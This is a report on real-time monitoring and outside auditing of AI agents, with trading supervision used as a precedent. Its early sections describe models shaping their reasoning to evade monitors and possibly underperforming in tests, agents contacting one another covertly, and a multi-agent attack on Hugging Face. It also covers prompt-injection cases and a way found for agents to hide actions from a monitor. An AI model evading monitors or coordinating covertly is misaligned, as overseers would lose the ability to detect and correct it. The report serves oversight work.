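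Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. When AISI tested models this way on competition mathematics, it estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Even a much smaller increase would let an agent plan more steps before any appeared in its trace.

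A model that can control how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to shape that reasoning for a monitor. OpenAI tested this control by asking models to follow arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed in tests.

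OpenAI points out that these tests mostly involved explicit instructions to evade, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. Both points are fair, but they are better reasons to release the model than to rely on the monitor, because a monitor is meant to catch the cases where the model's training has failed.

The reasons for the decline are in dispute. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which part of the model's reasoning is not in natural language, which would make it much harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text. This leaves open whether the design lets the model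 do more of its thinking outside the text.

Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had already called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. With Astra, OpenAI promised not to accept further decline in this monitoring beyond a certain limit, for which it gave no figure, unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well. Its later model GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter's author expects the monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they see both reasoning and actions.

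A company that only uses these models is in a worse position because it generally sees a summary of the reasoning, not the original. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. The invoice company would do better to base its monitor on tool calls, account numbers and approvals, and to treat any reasoning it receives as supplementary.

### When many agents work together

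Harm is harder to recognise when several agents each do part of it. Suppose one of the company's agents maintains the supplier database and another pays invoices. The first reads the notice and changes the account number. The second finds an invoice that matches the database and pays it. Zhang and colleagues' sequence rules compare a pending action only with earlier records in the same trace, so a rule on edited suppliers would not flag either trace.

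Agents also tend to trust what other agents tell them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a phishing email contains instructions and a false claim that they come from a trusted source. An agent that sorts security alerts passes the claim on, and the next agent adds the sender to a list of approved addresses. Without a monitor, the system releases the malicious mail and reports the case as resolved. When a monitor is present, a fixed rule selects the change to the approved list, and the AI model traces that change back to the email.

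The results with several agents are good but cover easy cases. In one simulation, an outsider tried to talk a group of agents into revealing a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent tried to get a colleague to destroy a data store by presenting it as routine maintenance. The monitor caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens in the two simulations than a monitor that read everything. But the harmless runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, the usual cause of false alarms. In the maintenance simulation, the fixed rules selected nothing in the harmless runs.

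Comparing every agent's trace with every other agent's becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July tests would make 719,400 pairs. Monitoring the things that agents share, such as databases, servers and message channels, takes less work. For example, the invoice company could use one fixed rule to pause any payment to an account number that any agent has changed in the past 30 days, whichever agent makes the payment.

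That approach works only for channels the company knows about, and OpenAI's agents made their own. OpenAI has since begun to measure how readily its models look for one another. In a sample of Sol's runs on tasks like those in July, 43% of the reasoning traces contained speculation about other agents and how to reach them. The share for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs. In a separate test, OpenAI planted a message board full of improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI has also seen contact between agents that work for the same user in the same program during internal use, which these tests do not cover.

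A large group of agents is in one respect easier to catch than a single agent, because any member can trigger an alert. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each one, and those chances were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of raising at least one alert. The chances would not be fully independent, since copies of one model tend to behave alike and a monitor may misjudge them all in the same way. Still, OpenAI got an alert in June, but its staff treated it as a problem with one test. A monitor for many agents therefore needs to group related alerts, so that a reviewer sees one incident with 700 participants rather than 700 separate five-minute cases.

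Grouping the agents' traces requires identifiers that link them. Within one company, good logging provides these. But if the agent that edits the database belongs to the invoice company and the agent that pays belongs to its payment provider, each company's monitor sees only half of the sequence, and neither company has the right to read the other's log.

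## Who could audit agents from outside the company?

An outside auditor could read the logs of both the invoice company and its payment provider if both agreed or a law required it. But in 2026, the outside assessors with the deepest access worked inside the companies that build the models. Even if the invoice agent ran on Claude, they could not have read its trace, because Anthropic does not let them see customer data. The deployer and the developer therefore need separate audits, and perhaps different auditors.

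### Five kinds of auditor

An auditor of agents has to understand how agents fail, be free of pressure from the company and see the records. It also needs some legal power to demand them, and enough staff and computing to keep checking after its first report. The ratings below for internal auditors and insurers are based on how those groups usually work, not on results from auditing agents.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access to records | Legal power | Continuous work |
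|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's internal audit | Strong on company rules, often weak on AI | Low | Broad at the deployer, none at the developer | None outside the company | Yes |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Varies, but they can hire specialists | Depends on what else they sell to the client | By contract | None, unless a law requires the audit | Yes, while the client pays |
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on AI models | Good on funding, weaker on access | By agreement with the developer | None | Limited by staff |
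| Government institutes | Strong on security | Good | By voluntary agreement | None under those agreements | Possible |
| Insurers | Few past losses to learn from | Mixed | By the terms of the policy | By contract | Mostly at renewal or after a claim |

The invoice company's internal auditors could begin at once. They can open the agent's log, compare it with the bank statement and question Keller and Ortiz. But they work for the company, so a supplier that never received its 4,800 euros has little reason to accept their findings. Their most useful job may be to check every month that the log has no missing fields, so that an outside auditor can rely on a complete record later.

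Accounting and consulting firms have far more staff than small non-profits and are used to handling confidential records, but they often sell other services to the same clients. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

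Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. That doesn't answer the objection to Accenture. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. It is hard to see how Accenture, a paid business partner, meets that condition. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics go further and compare private AI auditors in general to accounting firms with conflicts of interest. They want governments to regulate instead.

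Non-profit evaluators have the best record of examining AI models. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to models. It is funded by individuals, foundations and public bodies such as AISI, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It has also criticised a company whose cooperation it needs. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used Anthropic's models.

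METR is constrained by hiring as well as by money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to find enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and such ties will be common in a field this small. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

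Government institutes don't depend on the companies for funding, and they bring skills that others lack. Anthropic credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent to find weaknesses. CAISI found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. When it combined them with a prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website they had logged in to, which for an invoice agent could include the bank's.

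However, CAISI tested the security of a product and did not audit what agents had done for customers. It also worked under a voluntary agreement, so it could not have insisted on access.

An insurer could require a tamper-evident log before it covers an agent's mistakes, and refuse a claim if the log is missing. It has a reason to care what an audit finds, because it pays when the agent does harm. But it would look for evidence that predicts claims, which may not be the evidence that a victim or a regulator needs.

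### What METR asked developers for

On 14 October 2026 METR proposed terms for outside assessments. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

A pilot at OpenAI that summer shows why these terms matter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information,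 and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

METR had already published ideas on 28 July for investigating incidents. Tom's Guide summarises its approach as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. For the Hugging Face breach, transcripts show what the agents did. Interviews could show why staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, and training records might show how the models had learned to cheat.

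Auditors need a great deal of computing to read transcripts because there are so many of them. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, an auditor using an AI model to read a million actions a day would process about 4 million tokens a minute. Currently, the audited company often supplies the computing, as OpenAI did for METR's Hugging Face investigation.

### Six researchers inside Anthropic

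On 15 October, the day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

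Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for its competitors. METR assesses several of those competitors, including OpenAI. According to Clubic, Anthropic tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The six METR researchers work separately from the rest of the organization, and even METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

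METR holds the highest of three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
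- In the third, evaluators have similar rights to publish and access comparable to an employee's.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for outside evaluators: expertise, independence, enough access to examine training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The expertise includes being able to notice when a test fails because a model is only pretending to be aligned.

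Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike those banks, Anthropic chose its own examiner, and METR's team is smaller than the teams that examine large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. AI tools can do some of the reading, but METR's August investigation showed that people still have to check much of that work.

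### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for the first phase with four organisations, each of which has a defined task. OpenAI says this phase also meets its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

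1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about detectable reasoning matters most for real-time auditing, because many monitors read the model's reasoning text. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

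METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than the one it wanted. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, according to thezvi, asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. The agreement instead covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It will receive saved versions of the model, transcripts of its attempts and records from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of the monitors, but they have not agreed on its scope.

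Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. This looks to thezvi like contract work for OpenAI, which may well be useful but is not an audit.

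| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | One defined task each, with a second possible for METR |
| Duration | Reuters gives no end date | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027; METR and Goodfire unclear |
| Contact with staff | Much like a colleague's | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
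| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others |
| Redaction | Only in narrow, predefined categories | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified, without revealing its content | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

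None of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This is the programme's most serious gap. An assessor could study models, training data and alignment tests for months without examining decisions like the one to keep testing after the alert of 27 June. By contrast, METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish findings about Anthropic's practices.

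### Who may talk to whom

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argues that outside researchers learn from employees what they are missing. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

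Another rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. For example, Apollo could report an engineer's claim that a team ignored an alert if the alert and the team's response are in records it can read. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

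One reason to ask the company to confirm such accounts is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But combined with an approved list, the rule gives OpenAI a say in who speaks and what the public learns from them. It falls well short of the private interviews METR proposed.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Even if they do, they may still know little about how staff make decisions.

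The dispute is sharper because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. It said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

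All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, according to thezvi, and they regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls that in his last week, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, given that Altman had already promised it.

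The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if the company had good grounds, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less. Clear written rules on what staff can share, with protection for those who follow them, would help assessors either way.

### What redaction leaves for the public

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Facts that are essential to judging a model's risks can also be valuable to a competitor.

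For example, METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

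uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, gives more detail, though the site is a weak source. By its account, METR had deep access from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

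A right to redact anything non-public covers much more than the "narrow" categories Anthropic announced in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. METR was still able to publish a conclusion that alarmed many readers, which suggests that Anthropic did not control the verdict, but readers couldn't check much of the evidence behind it.

Similar redactions to an audit of an agent could remove the trace supporting a finding that the agent broke a payment rule. As a partial remedy, the auditor could publish a hash of each document it relied on. A court that later obtained a document could then confirm that it was the one the auditor had read.

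### Live activity or past records

None of these arrangements amounts to real-time auditing, because no outsider checks the agents' actions as they happen.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, risk reports, incidents and practices | Continuing access, but published reviews cover past periods |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Past |
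| Apollo at OpenAI | Training records, flagged behaviour and internal use | Past records and new tests |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Past records and new tests |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests and their results | Past results and new tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Possibly live, but in training only |
| CAISI and OpenAI | The security of ChatGPT Agent | New tests of a product |

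Goodfire comes closest to live auditing, but OpenAI's researchers are the first to act on what it finds. METR's team at Anthropic could presumably look at current activity, as an employee could, but the terms Reuters describes do not assign it to watch agents or respond to alerts.

Reviews of written reports arrive much later. METR published its assessments of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* appeared in May and assessed four developers, which supplied internal models and private information and approved what METR could disclose. The assessment is meant to be repeated periodically.

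An outside auditor can be useful without reading every action as it happens. The developer's or deployer's own software can check each tool call, while the auditor tests that software, samples the records and confirms that nobody has altered them. In a three-week pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood tested a monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot, so the results were becoming outdated before the researchers had finished. Auditors would have to repeat such tests after every major change.

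### What a standing auditor would still need

Developers currently decide who is competent to assess them. An accrediting body could take over that decision, but it would need a fair way to test candidates, and it is difficult to test their predictions about how a model will behave. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that test results may be a poor guide to behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more for a group of agents than for a single model.

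Testing people who audit logs should be easier. The accrediting body could plant violations in a set of records and see who finds them. The records should also include cases with too little evidence for a verdict, because a good auditor has to recognise those.

The auditor would also need secure access to logs. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor with copies of many companies' logs would be a far more attractive target. Keeping the records on the company's own devices, as OpenAI did in the pilot, reduces that risk but lets the company control what the auditor sees. It may be better for the auditor to receive only hashes of the records as the agents work, and to open selected records on the company's premises.

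Neither Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms nor thezvi's account of OpenAI's includes a power to order a halt. An outsider who saw the alert of 27 June could have advised OpenAI to stop the test, but could not have forced it to. The power could be narrow. An auditor might be allowed to pause one test or one group of agents for a day, until a senior manager outside the team has reviewed the evidence. Even that would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because monitors raise many false alarms.

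Somebody has to pay for those mistakes. An auditor that had to pay for every unnecessary halt would rarely order any halt, and a small non-profit could not afford to do the work if it were liable for every harmful action it missed. But complete immunity would give the auditor little reason to be careful. One compromise is to hold the auditor liable only if it fails to carry out checks it agreed to, and to leave the company responsible for what its agents do.

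The last requirement is money that the audited company does not control. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. Donations can pay for METR's work at a few developers but are unlikely to cover audits of thousands of deployers. Fees from the audited companies could cover them, but an auditor might go easy on a client it wants to keep. A common fund could avoid both problems if companies paid into it and an independent body used it to assign auditors. The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries, or auditors would still depend on free model access from the companies they examine.

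## How do financial markets supervise trading programs?

Automated trading is the closest working precedent for supervising AI agents. Trading programs send orders within thousandths or millionths of a second, so no person can approve each one. Regulators in the US and the EU therefore require the firm that sends the orders to check them as it trades. US regulators also collect a standard record of every order, which lets them reconstruct events afterwards.

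### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

A broker with access to an exchange can let a customer, such as a hedge fund, send orders under the broker's identifier. By 2010 some brokers allowed these orders to go straight to the exchange without any automatic check, a practice called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the agency illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the total is:

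1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Two minutes would have been very fast by the standards of the 2026 agent incidents, but it is too slow here. The SEC concluded that checks made after an order has left are inadequate. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's system must be reasonably designed to block an order if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
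- its price or size is outside appropriate limits, or it looks like a duplicate
- it fails a legal requirement that applies before an order enters the market
- the customer may not trade that security.

The broker must also limit access to people and accounts it has approved, and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

These checks resemble permission checks for agents, but they also cover running totals. A limit of $10,000 a day, for example, would stop the third of the five $4,800 transfers that Marín and Chaudhary describe.

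The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks. Before the rule, some brokers relied on customers' assurances that controls were in place. A broker may now delegate certain regulatory checks, but only to a customer that is also a registered broker, and the delegating broker remains responsible for them. A similar rule for agents would require the invoice company or its bank to run the payment checks instead of trusting the agent's vendor to do so.

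The broker must review how well the controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US brokers, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification. FINRA also requires the people who design trading algorithms to register.

The SEC let each broker set its own limits, which makes sense because a limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small firm. But a broker can set its limits badly, or fail to connect them to its trading system, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong.

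### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, just over a year after most of the rule took effect, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with orders. According to the SEC, the fault dated from 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order router and broke a function it no longer used but had not removed. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers but missed one, and nobody checked, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

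When trading opened, customer orders on that server triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order had been filled and kept sending more. In about 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, or roughly 1,500 a second, compared with 1,000 a second for the SEC's hypothetical program.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight lost more than $460 million on these unwanted positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

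The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, a simple test that would have exposed the fault almost at once. It also found that Knight's tool for monitoring its financial risk could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its capital limits, and that the firm's procedures for installing code and responding to incidents were inadequate. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

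Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, and nobody acted on them. OpenAI's staff also let their test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. In both cases, an automatic stop would have been more useful than another warning.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was the greater deterrent. The case also shows the risk of relying on a legal duty alone. The rule already required controls that could have limited the damage, but the SEC did not establish that Knight lacked them until after the loss.

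### Europe's alerts and kill function

EU law is more specific about what a firm must do while its programs are trading. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, which covers investment firms that use trading algorithms. RTS 6 distinguishes controls before an order, alerts during trading, and controls afterwards on the firm's market and credit risks.

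The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes them in its handbook. The monitoring article in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to watch all algorithmic trading under its trading code in real time for signs of disorder, including its clients' trading, and to look across markets if it trades in several. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must do this monitoring. An agent's deployer could likewise have a separate team monitor the agent alongside the team that wants the task finished.

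A companion European Union regulation requires trading venues, such as stock exchanges, to generate alerts within five seconds. At Knight's rate, an alert at five seconds would have come after about 7,400 of the firm's 4 million orders, although someone would still have had to act on it.

RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. It does not reverse completed trades, so it would have limited Knight's losses but left Knight holding the shares it had already bought. A stop command for an AI agent likewise does not undo completed actions. It is also harder to carry out, because a trading firm knows which venues hold its open orders, while an agent may have left unfinished work with services that nobody has listed.

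### A record of every order

Under these rules, the firm checks orders in real time, and the regulator only investigates later.

Those investigations used to be slow. For decades US regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which they replaced with an electronic version in the late 1980s. Separate systems later recorded orders in particular markets, but combining their records was laborious and error-prone, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single system for all US stock and options markets.

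Brokers and exchanges report each event in an order's life by the next trading day. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange fills 6,000 shares and the second broker cancels the rest. The trail then works as follows:

1. The first broker reports that it received the order and passed it on, using its own order number.
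2. The second broker reports receiving the order, sending it to the exchange and cancelling the remainder.
3. The exchange reports the order's arrival, the trade and the cancellation.
4. A central processor matches the order numbers and gives the whole chain a single identifier.

A regulator can then follow the order from start to finish, or use a coded customer number to follow one customer across several brokers. An auditor needs this kind of link when one company's agent passes work to another's.

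Cancelled orders are an important part of the record because they can reveal "spoofing", in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them, moves the price, and then cancels. The electronic blue sheets contain only completed trades, so they cannot reveal spoofing. Blocked attempts matter in an agent's log for the same reason.

The audit trail recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the annual volume planners expected in 2016. Dividing the system's 2025 budget of $248 million by that volume gives about $1.60 per million events, so records in a fixed format are evidently cheap to collect, even at this scale. Their value is harder to measure, but CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has used them to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders.

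### From the 2010 crash to working rules

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The "flash crash" briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA, and added urgency to work the SEC had already begun.

| Rule | Adopted | In full operation | Time from the crash to full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (15c3-5) | November 2010 | November 2011 | About 19 months |
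| RTS 6 | July 2016 | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| Consolidated Audit Trail (Rule 613) | July 2012 | July 2024 | 14 years 2 months |

The SEC adopted the market access rule quickly because it had proposed it in January 2010, more than three months before the crash. Most of the brokers' duties began in July 2011. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011), the SEC gave them until November to meet the rest.

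The SEC proposed the audit trail 20 days after the crash, but competing exchanges had to agree on a joint plan. The SEC approved that plan only in November 2016, and brokers began reporting in stages from 2020. Each broker could build its own order checks, but the audit trail required thousands of firms to describe their orders in the same way. Similarly, companies that run agents can add permission checks now but have no common log format.

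### The dispute over cost and security

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was more than four times that, partly because trading activity had grown. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Brokers and exchanges fought over who should pay, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement.

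The SEC then let the operators save money by doing less. For example, they may now delete data more than five years old, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. The 2026 budget fell to about $156 million. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, argues in *The CAT’s Out of Sync* that extending deadlines by 9 to 24 hours would save more. Regulators who work from past records can probably tolerate that delay, though even a minute's delay would be too long for a broker's own checks.

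The other objection is that one database holds the trading history of everyone in the market. The original plan included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC removed these in stages between 2020 and January 2026, so regulators now see a coded number and have to ask the broker which customer it belongs to. That slows investigations, but a thief who copied the database would not get customers' names. SIFMA still considers the data extremely sensitive and wants stronger protection. The SEC proposed new security rules in 2020 but later withdrew them.

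Some conservative critics went further and called for abolishing the system. FINRA (2026) defended it in June as essential to market oversight, but FINRA is not neutral, because its subsidiary operates the system.

On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to keep the audit trail but take control of it from the exchanges and FINRA, and to fund it with money from Congress. Brokers would report substantially the same information as now. The law firm Katten points out in National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* that 29 organisations jointly own the system, which has made it hard to manage. Katten also expects brokers and their customers to keep paying indirectly, because the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges. The proposal is open for comment until 60 days after its official publication, and the existing rules still apply.

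A central database of agents' traces would be more controversial, because a trace reveals far more than an order does. This is another reason for each company to keep its full records and give outsiders only the hashes.

### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its evaluator scheme to bank supervision rather than to trading rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, permanently stations examiners at the largest ones. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and test whether the bank's risk controls work. They do not approve individual loans or trades, so they are not real-time auditors either.

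Bank examiners have much stronger legal powers than an AI evaluator. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Banks fund this work through fees, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes the examiners' findings. Examiners' reports are confidential, though, so the public learns more from METR.

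Strong powers help only if supervisors use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading is much easier to supervise than the work of a general-purpose agent.

| | Trading orders | Agents' actions |
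|---|---|---|
| Format | Security, price, quantity, buy or sell | Any message, command or click |
| Place | Exchanges and other regulated venues | Any service on the internet |
| Participants | Registered brokers, each with an identifier | Anyone who can call a model |
| Typical test | Is the order too large, or too far from the market price? | Did the user want this? |

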